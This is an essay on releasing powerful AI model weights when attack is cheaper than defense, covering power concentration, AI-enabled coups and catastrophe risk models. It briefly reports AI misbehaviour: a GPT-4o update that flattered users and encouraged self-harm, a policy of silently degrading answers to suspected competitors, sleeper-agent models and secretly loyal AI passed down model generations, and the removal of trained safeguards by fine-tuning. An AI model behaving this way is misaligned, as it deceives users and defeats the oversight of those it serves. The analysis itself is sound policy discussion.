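# Open release of powerful AI models when attack is easier than defense

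## Open weights, offense dominance and concentrated power

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Supporters of releasing powerful models this way argue, among other things, that it stops a few companies or governments from controlling the technology. This argument assumes that people who all have the same tools can protect themselves from one another with the resources they have. Critics answer that in some fields an attack may take far fewer resources than any adequate defense. In those fields, they argue, an open release would arm the people most willing to do harm, and nobody could undo the release.

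### What a developer gives up

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the calculation that uses them turns a question into a useful answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once trained, the model can be copied for almost nothing. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) takes up 60.8 GiB, about as much as a big video game, and runs on a single data-center processor. The most capable open-weight models are much larger, and running or retraining them still takes substantial hardware and skill.

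A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Customers reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests). Some developers also let paying customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), but the developer still keeps the file of weights.

People often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Open-source software comes with its source code and a license that lets anyone change and redistribute it. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to source code is the training data and training program, which most developers don't release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. But *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo among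 models released with their data and code. The distinction matters less for misuse than for building new models, since an attacker needs only the weights.

A developer that releases a model's weights mostly loses the ability to act afterwards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs automated systems that screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can shut down the accounts behind them, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. A developer can do neither when users run a downloaded model themselves. It can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the filter is a separate program that users can choose not to run. Refusals trained into the model itself are only slightly harder to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of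 open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

The same paper uses two OpenAI models to show that open weights are harder to withdraw than a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Four months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users of the hosting site Hugging Face were soon downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a comparable fault, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version and asked people to switch. A hosting site can remove a file, which deters casual users, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that a determined attacker could retrain the model for harm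 and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

Closed models are not fully secure either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. Thieves might also steal a closed model's weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Keeping a model on a server therefore gives imperfect protection against misuse, but it lets the developer fix flaws after finding them. The developer permanently loses that option once it releases the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the decision. The framework is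 not hostile to open release, since its co-developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, is itself a leading publisher of open weights.

### The offense–defense balance

Scholars of war have long compared the cost of attack with the cost of defense. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave this comparison an influential form in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbors less safe. He defined offense as having the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. He then separated two questions that people tend to conflate. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival puts into forces that could attack. The second is whether striking first is an advantage, given the forces both sides already have. The first question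 bears mainly on arms races, and the second on whether a crisis turns into a war. States that only want to keep what they have can all be fairly secure at once when defense is cheap, but when it is expensive, even peaceful states have reason to arm and to worry about who moves first.

The spending question is mainly what carries over to AI. Here, the offense–defense balance is the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of preventing or absorbing the attack. The definition includes absorbing attacks because a vaccine stockpile or offline backups can blunt an attack that nobody managed to stop. A domain such as computer security or infectious disease is offense-dominant if serious attacks cost far less than adequate defense, and defense-dominant if adequate defense is affordable against most attackers.

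Those two definitions do not quite correspond, because what matters is whether the defender can afford protection, not just how much more it costs than an attack. If an attack costs a million dollars and protection costs a hundred million, a rich country facing a handful of such attackers can still pay. If an attack costs a thousand dollars but protection costs more than any government will ever spend, the country remains exposed. Jervis's states were also few, knew who their rivals were, and could deter them by threatening to retaliate. The potential victims of a released model lack that advantage, because an anonymous person who has downloaded the model is much harder to deter.

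The balance between offense and defense differs across domains and changes over time. Jervis gives the example of the First World War, when the strength of the defense made it very hard for Britain and France to push the German army out of France. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. It draws no such conclusion about software, because a tool that finds flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

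The world as a whole therefore has no single offense-defense balance. "An offense-dominant world" is shorthand for a world in which at least one catastrophic kind of attack is much easier than the defense against it. One kind is enough, because excellent computer security doesn't help if a small group can start a pandemic that nobody can contain. The definition is limited to catastrophic attacks because fraud and vandalism are also easy to commit and hard to prevent, and societies live with both.

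### Power concentration and the open-weight lag

Open release is supposed to guard against concentrated power, which here means control over decisive AI capability by so few people that others can no longer check them. A large market share alone does not meet this definition, because a company could sell most of the world's AI subscriptions and still lose in court, lose customers to a rival or have to obey a regulator.

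Writers on the subject shift between the strong and weak versions of the argument. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists as a possible benefit of open models that more people could use and develop AI without relying on a few rich technology companies. Tse and colleagues also cite more competition and lower barriers to entry, but they add that open weights give more people influence over how AI is governed. Cheaper products and more competitors are real gains, but evidence for them does not establish whether they would also restrain a government or company able to ignore everyone else.

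How much an open model can counter concentrated power depends partly on how it compares with the best closed models. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag in days. On December 3, 2026, it put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Any single figure is rough because the lag varies by capability.

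Shortening the lag between closed and open models helps limit concentrated power, because it reduces the head start that a few have over everyone else. But it also gives defenders less time to prepare for cheap attacks while the developer can still monitor who uses the capability and cut them off.

### How the question arose

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. It promised in its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) quoted that phrase the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quoted it. The copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

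The journalist Steven Levy asked the two co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whether a "Dr. Evil" would also benefit. Altman answered that most people are good, that humanity's collective strength already restrains its bad elements, and that many AIs would probably do the same. This was a plain statement of the assumption that defense is practical. He thought a single overwhelmingly powerful AI was far more dangerous, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

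Scott Alexander quoted this exchange within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, and was not persuaded. He imagined well-meaning people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T engine parts, though a small mistake in assembly blows up half the planet, and they mail the instructions to every household. No country can then monopolize the bomb, but within a week assembly mistakes have destroyed both halves of the planet.

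The bombs in the parable go off by accident, and accidents were also Alexander's main concern. He feared that openness would let the most careless person in the world set the pace of AI development when nobody knew how to control a system smarter than its makers. He thought openness would be a sensible way to prevent anyone from having sole possession of AI if progress was slow and AI stayed easy to control, but reckless if progress was sudden and control difficult. So the idea that the right policy depends on circumstances was there from the start, but Alexander focused on the speed of progress and the ease of control rather than on how hard it is to defend against attacks.

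Some people inside OpenAI had similar thoughts. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an early email quoted by Willison (2024) that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open", and that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. Krakovna (2016) observed in *Clopen AI* that by August 2016 the AI safety community was itself divided over openness.

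The first thorough academic treatment was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). It separated the technical problem of making AI do what its designers intend from the political problem of getting the people who control it to use it for the common good. Bostrom thought openness was mostly harmful for the technical problem. If everyone works from the same code and ideas, the leaders in the race end up close together, and a developer that needs six more months to install a safety mechanism may have to give up its lead to a less careful competitor.

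He found that openness could either ease or worsen the political problem. A close race makes it less likely that one developer monopolizes the benefits, as OpenAI had argued. But once everybody has the algorithms, computing power determines who comes out ahead, so influence follows existing wealth and government power. And if computers are already sufficient and only a last insight is missing, openness could even raise the odds that a tiny group supplies it and captures everything.

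Bostrom also connected openness with the offense–defense balance. He imagined biotechnology maturing to the point where engineering a destructive microorganism is cheap and protecting the environment against it is prohibitively expensive. In a world of many independent actors, he wrote, somebody would eventually release it, whether by accident, for blackmail, in war or out of apocalyptic conviction, and the chance of avoiding this would fall as more actors gained access. For example, if each holder independently has a one in ten thousand chance of releasing the organism in a given year, the chance of a year without a release is 99 percent with a hundred holders and about 37 percent with ten thousand.

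Bostrom named cyberwarfare and drones as other fields where offense might have the advantage. His preferred remedy was an institution capable of robust global coordination, which he said need not mean rule by a small group. He suggested that coordination might be easier if fewer actors had advanced AI to begin with, but he gave no overall verdict on openness.

For some years, people debating open release had few cases to draw on. When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, critics worried mainly about research norms. ACM SIGAI, the AI group of a computing society, cited the Electronic Frontier Foundation's complaint that the decision endangered open publication. Meta released LLaMA, the first entry in Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, in February 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on a number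 of benchmarks, and that August OpenAI published its first open weights since GPT-2.

The pace picked up in 2026. In July, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, unveiled Kimi K3 and said that it rivaled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A week later, a coalition of technology companies asked American policymakers to promote open weights, Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Anthropic soon called it a major cyberattack risk. In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, by some margin the strongest American open-weight model at the time. Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the startup Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

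Some of the arguments made from 2015 to 2017 do not apply to open weights, because Alexander and Bostrom were writing about ideas and source code, while companies now publish finished models. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that he and other early critics had pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone who had it run a frontier laboratory. Training turned out to need enormous computing power, and the owner of a downloaded model can use it but not improve on it. He now calls himself neutral on open weights. Of the remaining dangers, he finds deliberate misuse by people more troubling than an open-weight AI escaping control. The debate over misuse centers on how hard defense is, and on whether a policy that protects against concentrated power when defense is easier than attack would bring catastrophe when attack is easier.

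## The case for open release as a check on concentrated power

People who defend open release as a protection against concentrated power usually fear either that a few companies will collect most of the money from AI and set the terms for everyone else, or that someone will use AI to take over a country. The technology companies' letter of July 2026 is mainly about the first fear. The argument that open release protects against a takeover takes more steps, and its supporters have worked it out elsewhere.

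### The letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) when it came out on July 24 (Fortune, 2026). By August 2 it had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Willison thinks the letter is an attempt to prevent a government ban or limit on open weights. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*). Anthropic published its own position instead.

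The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If intruders breach a closed model, or it fails in ways that outsiders cannot detect, everyone who depends on it has the same problem at once. A dispute with the government can have a similar effect. In the summer of 2026 the White House flagged a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models, and the company disputed how serious it was. Export controls followed and forced its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, Axios reported. A business running a downloaded model would still have had its copy.

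The economic argument for open release is that open weights let many organizations build on the same model, so developers, cloud providers and chipmakers all face more rivals. Prices then fall, and customers can change suppliers without losing what they have built. Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that he would pay ten times today's prices for AI without hesitation, and that a few companies could charge him that much if they had no open-weight competition.

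On security, the signatories say that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. Brookings adds that the safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders trying to find and patch flaws. The letter concedes "real and distinct risks". Once the weights are released, the developer no longer controls them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. David Siegel, a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, also conceded in an article for Fortune (2026) that released software is itself a capability, whereas a scientific paper only describes one. He still favored openness, because closed models leak too and let a few firms decide what everyone else may build.

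Neither the signatories nor Siegel addresses the possibility that a defender with a comparable model still lacks the resources to win. The signatories' main evidence is the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. This example favors their case because one programmer's fix can protect every user who installs it, but it provides little evidence about threats that nobody can patch.

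Many signatories also stand to gain. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia does well when many customers train and run models and none is large enough to design its own chips. Self-interest doesn't explain as well why Google and OpenAI signed, since they still depend on selling access to closed models. But they risked little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to release anything.

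### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

The political argument starts from the fact that nobody can rule alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organization Forethought, point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. In established democracies, soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so someone plotting a coup has trouble finding the first recruits.

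Suppose AI surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, hacking and administration, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. A leader who commands such systems no longer has to persuade an army. Strikes and civil disobedience lose their force because AI can do the strikers' jobs. Even the people who backed the coup lose their bargaining power afterwards, since the new ruler can replace them. Discussing the history of democracy in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson said that industrialization made an educated, free population an advantage to a country, and that AI could take that advantage away.

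Davidson and colleagues stress that all this requires AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, when they wrote, but they thought it plausible within five or ten years. It doesn't require a fully automated army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. The authors expect militaries to be cautious about handing weapons to AI, but also expect competition between states to push them into it.

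They describe three ways in which a small group could gain the necessary control. One is to build AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey presidential orders. Designers could train the systems to refuse illegal orders, but in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law requires, and generals may not want a machine to decide. A war or an emergency would also leave less time to test the systems.

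Another way is through secret loyalties. A chief executive who has replaced most of the company's researchers with AI systems that obey only him could have them build a next generation that secretly serves him too. That generation could pass this loyalty on to its successors, one of which the armed forces might eventually buy. Military testers might miss it, especially if the company is so far ahead that nobody else has the expertise to check its work. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they get a chance to act on it. Davidson and colleagues call the existing deceptions basic and easy to discover, so these experiments show that hidden goals are possible but not that they would survive a serious audit.

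The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else and use it to develop weapons, break into military systems or outmaneuver their political opponents. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow both between companies and within them. Fewer companies will be able to afford the largest training runs, governments may merge projects for security, and AI that automates AI research could put the leader far ahead. Inside the leading company, executives could demand unmonitored use of a model while keeping it from their staff. If AI had replaced most of the researchers, hardly anyone else would know how capable the model was.

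The paper also lists evidence against this forecast. In a dataset of notable models, only four groups trained the most expensive ones between 2000 and 2020, while more than twenty did so afterwards. Companies such as DeepSeek have also come close to the frontier with relatively little computing power. The paper treats these trends as weaker than the pressures toward concentration. That judgment depends heavily on AI research speeding up once AI does it, since rising costs alone have not kept newcomers out so far.

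### Which routes open weights could block

Open weights would help most against exclusive access to powerful AI. If opposition parties, courts, journalists and smaller countries had models close to the best, a plotter would gain less from superior advice or better hacking tools. How much less depends on how far open models lag behind the best ones and how fast AI improves during that lag. Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates, or nine times the usual speed. Raschka estimated that the best open models are 93 days behind. If that lag persisted at nine times the usual speed, it would amount to more than two years of ordinary progress, so a lag that looks harmless today could become decisive.

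Open weights would help somewhat against secret loyalties. Outsiders could study a released model directly, and models from independent developers could check one another's work. But a proper audit, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, also needs the training data and ideally the training code, which most open-weight developers do not release. And a chief executive who wanted to hide a model's loyalty would not release its weights.

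Open weights do very little about AI that is openly loyal to a leader, because having a capable model on a laptop gives a citizen no say over who commands the army's drones. Release could even make the problem worse. A company that supplies a closed model to a government can write limits into the contract and enforce them on its servers, but officials who download an open model can train the limits out of it. Davidson and colleagues suggest addressing the problem with laws, divided chains of command and military AI from several suppliers.

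Their recommendations are also more selective than a general policy of open release. They write that making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but some capabilities are too dangerous to publish. They would share strategic and political skills widely, give hacking skills first to the people who protect critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee military research without making it public. For dangerous capabilities generally, they want access for auditors, legislators and other trusted outsiders, with more than one party watching how each uses it. Their report is therefore a strong argument against letting one group have the best AI to itself, but a much weaker one for giving that AI to everybody.

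### Howard's liberal case

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, trusts the public more. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps a license to develop them. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, while the people inside the company keep the full version.

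Howard then argued that licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI never becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argued, licensing would give a few companies an advantage so large that it could destroy society. In his view, licensing is therefore most dangerous in the scenario its advocates have in mind.

Howard also doubted that the restrictions would stop the people they were meant to stop. Thieves can copy model weights, insiders can sell them, and rich companies and governments can train their own models. The people left without full access would mostly be those who obey the law. Anyone who craves power would seek a job at one of the licensed companies or at the agency that issues the licenses, which he thought might become the most powerful group in the world. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective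 for addressing AI risks* also warns that companies lobbying for licenses could capture their regulators, though it accepts that open models need some guardrails.

The title of Howard's essay refers to the Enlightenment. For most of history, he wrote, societies reserved education and political power for an elite in the name of safety. Enlightenment thinkers asked what would happen if everyone could learn and vote, and the results proved the pessimists wrong. Howard asked the same question about AI. He argued that most people would use it to create things and protect each other, and that the world's best experts on hacking and biological weapons could develop defenses with full access to the strongest models. Governments, he thought, would punish harmful uses and secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories.

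This argument is attractive, but its comparison with voting overlooks how much harm one person can do with a cheap and catastrophic weapon. An election adds up everyone's choices, so one malicious voter among millions changes almost nothing. The majority can't outvote someone who holds such a weapon, and its good intentions help only if it can stop the attack or repair the damage.

Howard considered one hard case, in which somebody uses a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen. He admitted that securing every such printer would be a big job, but thought it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. He may be right, but this is a factual claim about how hard defense is in biology, and liberal principles cannot establish it. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below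 1 percent. AI has improved so quickly since 2023 that this part of his case now looks weak.

### The argument in six premises

No single author sets out the whole argument, but the letter, the coup report and Howard's essay together suggest the following version.

1. Advanced AI can do the work for which rulers have always needed other people's cooperation.
2. If nobody intervenes, control over the best AI will fall to a few companies or officials.
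3. Neither good intentions nor existing laws will reliably restrain those few.
4. Publishing the weights of powerful models gives many other people capabilities close to theirs.
5. People and institutions with roughly equal capabilities can restrain one another.
6. The harm that open release makes possible is smaller, or easier to recover from, than the harm it prevents.

The conclusion is that developers should publish the weights of powerful models and that governments should let them.

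The claim that AI can replace human cooperation is a forecast, which the coup report makes credible for AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts AI with the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more widely distributed. AI improves as its makers spend more on computing power, data and electricity, so it is moving into ever larger data centers. The essay warns that concentrated power could be the "default path", with either a few organizations or the AI itself in charge.

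Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives a recent example to support the premise about restraint. Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems, then reversed it after researchers objected. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the bad decision mattered less than the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. He regards many leaders of AI companies as thoughtful people but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system". The example also supports the other side, since public criticism did restrain the company, though it might not have if the company had been able to ignore everyone else. Konwinski does not think openness should override every other concern. He wants a well-funded research commons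 where scientists can work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory.

Whether publishing weights gives other people comparable capabilities depends on how far released models lag behind private ones and on who owns the computers needed to run them at scale. Even if people do end up with comparable capabilities, open release checks concentrated power only if they can use those capabilities to restrain one another.

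### When equals can restrain each other

People with equal access to AI can check concentrated power through defense or deterrence, but equal access alone provides neither. Suppose a hundred people each have the same AI and $1,000 to spend. If a ruinous attack costs $5,000 and protection costs $500, everyone can afford protection, and an attacker would need four partners to pay for one attempt. If the attack instead costs $50 and protection costs $5,000, anyone can ruin anyone else and nobody can afford protection, even though everyone still has the same AI. By pooling all their money, the hundred could protect only twenty people.

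Deterrence can sometimes substitute for defense. During the Cold War, neither superpower could reliably stop the other's nuclear missiles, but each could retaliate. Deterrence works when the victim knows who attacked and can still strike back, and when the attacker has something to lose. Those conditions rarely hold for anonymous users of a downloaded model, and deterrence does not prevent accidents.

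Equal access to powerful AI is more likely to prevent a coup than a mass killing. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had powerful AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. That is plausible even where defense is difficult. Someone seizing power has to overcome many opponents, act in the open and then hold on to power, which gives the opponents a known target and time to organize. A person who wants to start a pandemic doesn't have to do any of this and needs to succeed only once.

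Some people who favor dispersed power accept that it depends on defense. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, uses Switzerland as an example, according to Unchained. Its mountains made it hard for its small political units to attack each other or for outsiders to attack them, which helped keep power local. A flat country with the same political units might have ended up with one ruler.

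Buterin also explained to 80,000 Hours why rough equality might not last. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, a leader whose AI is twice as capable as its rivals' this year will have one twice as capable next year. If improvement speeds up as AI gets better, that ratio grows. In the worst case, the leader discovers a sudden leap and uses it to find all the other leaps before anyone catches up. Open release helps maintain equality only if it keeps pace with such changes, which requires developers near the frontier to continue publishing.

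### The reply: a monopoly on attack is worse

Supporters of open release can argue that a monopoly on powerful AI is more frightening when attacking is easy and defending is nearly impossible. The monopolist can strike anyone for very little money, and the victims can neither protect themselves nor threaten to strike back. Howard wrote that when one organization holds vast technological power, the rest of society lacks the same power to protect itself. He feared that a regime with AI surveillance might be safe even from violent revolution. On this view, open release is dangerous when attack is easier than defense, but it at least leaves victims some recourse.

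This reply shows that the ease of attack is no reason to trust whoever holds the weapons. It works best for weapons that victims could use to retaliate, such as drones or hacking tools aimed at a government's systems. A ruler who knows that the population can retaliate has some reason not to attack. The reply is much weaker for an engineered pandemic. Having the same model would not protect the victims if no adequate defense exists, and they may never learn whom to retaliate against.

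Most people who seize a country want to rule it, which gives them a reason not to destroy it, although many rulers have committed atrocities anyway. If a very large number of people have a powerful model, one of them may want only to destroy. A monopoly on such models could therefore make oppression more likely and indiscriminate mass killing less likely. Which risk is worse depends on how likely each is and how long the oppression would last. Davidson and colleagues think AI could keep a coup's leaders in power indefinitely.

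The reply also compares open release only with monopoly, though there are other options, such as delay. Buterin ran nine Twitter polls, which Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, called extremely unscientific but probably informative. In all nine, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by a decade to letting a single company, government or international body monopolize it. This suggests that fear of concentrated power is common, at least among the people who answered, but Buterin didn't ask whether they wanted everyone to have the technology.

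Limited sharing among trusted outsiders, which Davidson and colleagues prefer for dangerous capabilities, also avoids a monopoly. Supporters of open release can ask who chooses those outsiders, and what happens when a leader no longer wants them watching. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power. A president could cancel an auditor's access by order but could not recall weights that millions of people have downloaded. The permanence that makes release so risky when attack is easier than defense also makes it hard for a would-be dictator to undo. This protection weakens with time because the downloaded copies stay as capable as they were at release, while the people who control the frontier can keep building better models and stop publishing them.

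## The case for withholding release where attacks are cheap

Someone who wants to keep a dangerous model's weights private can agree with Altman that most people are good and still worry about rare exceptions among a very large number of users. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) develops this worry in detail, but it is about technology in general, so applying its argument to model weights takes extra steps.

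### Easy nukes

An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Partly for that reason, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current from a battery through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

In his story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in the 1930s and tries to keep it secret. He can't persuade his colleagues to drop the subject without telling them why, and anyone he tells may tell others. The government bans nuclear physics, but students wonder why and some work it out. Once the secret is out, the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, but people have hidden some. Nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious destroy many cities. In the optimistic version, a harsh police state survives without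 glass or electricity. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

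The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop practically every serious crime before it happens. Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, especially when their own security is at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many want money, power or comfort, while a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly hurt them.

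Bostrom calls the danger in the story a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, under these conditions, the apocalyptic residual will very probably use it to devastate civilization. The more destructive a single attack is, the harder the technology can be to use and still pose this danger. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities might escape destruction. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after one release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. The worst task an AI model makes feasible therefore matters more than the number of harmful tasks it can help with.

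### Counting the holders

Suppose that N people hold a model that can help with such an attack. Each has an independent chance p of attempting a catastrophe in a given year, and defenses stop a share d of the attempts. One holder's chance of causing a catastrophe is then p(1−d). The chance that none of them causes one is (1−p(1−d))^N, so the yearly chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p(1−d))^N

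If p is one in a million, the formula gives these results:

| Holders | Attempts that defenses stop | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | none | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 1% | 9.5% |

If defenses stop 99 of every 100 attempts, a million holders of a model are still about a thousand times as dangerous as ten holders facing no defenses. Defenses would have to stop 99.999 percent of attempts to make the million no more dangerous than the ten.

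Nobody knows the value of p. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but he bases this on the variety of human character rather than a count. He also points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. To count toward p, a person must make a serious attempt that year as well as want to cause a catastrophe. If p were one in a billion, a million undefended holders would pose a yearly risk of only 0.1 percent. A release adds risk only through attempts that existing tools would not have made possible.

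Comparing ten holders with a million also exaggerates the difference between closed and open models, because closed models have millions of users too. The closed developer's advantage is that its screening and account bans have the same effect as a higher d. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, published by Anthropic, of people who hid their locations and tried to get Claude to help make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These cases don't show how many others Anthropic missed, but if those users had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no developer would have seen their requests.

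### What independence and a constant p leave out

Real attackers influence each other. A war, a new ideology or one well-publicized attack could inspire many people to try in the same year. Suppose nobody tries in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth each holder's chance is ten in a million. The average is still one in a million, but a million undefended holders now cause a catastrophe in about 10 percent of years instead of 63 percent. However, each bad year brings about ten attempts, and hospitals and vaccine factories that could handle one outbreak may not be able to handle ten.

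Holders also differ in how likely they are to attack, but the formula treats them all as equally likely and each year as independent. At the other extreme, one person in a million would certainly attack and nobody else ever would. A random million holders would then have a 63 percent chance of including at least one attacker. A group with no attackers would stay safe every year, so the risk over ten years would also be 63 percent, rather than the more than 99.9 percent the formula gives.

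People planning an attack have a special reason to look for a model without safeguards, so most of them could be among the first million people to download it, and very few among the next ten million.

A small group of holders can still be dangerous. In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt (2026) recalls that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of researchers. In 1971, smallpox had broken out in the town of Aralsk after a test of the virus on an island in the Aral Sea, and the authorities concealed the outbreak for decades. Ten holders like that would have a p far above one in a million, for accidents as well as attacks.

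The constant d may be the formula's weakest part. Esvelt argues that defenses which usually work against blind evolution will fail badly against a competent attacker who can see and design around them. A vaccine that would stop 99 percent of natural strains could stop none of the strains engineered to evade it. Attackers can also learn from each other's failures, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

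Despite these uncertainties, a very large reduction in the number of holders is worth much more than a modest one. Bostrom makes a similar point about motives. Suppose a program halved the number of people who want to destroy civilization. Nobody knows whether a future technology would let one person do it or would require thousands. The program would prevent a catastrophe only if the number required fell between the new total and the old one. Assuming each order of magnitude is about equally likely, Bostrom estimates that the program would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. By the same logic, halving the number of people who hold a dangerous model would achieve little, while cutting it from a million to ten would reduce the risk much more because it spans five orders of magnitude.

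### Why the other holders cannot keep the peace

The threat of retaliation does little to stop anonymous attackers, and it does nothing to prevent accidents or deter someone who is willing to die. Bostrom concludes that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every attacker were certain to be caught. These limits count against Altman's hope in 2015 that many good people with AI would restrain the few bad ones.

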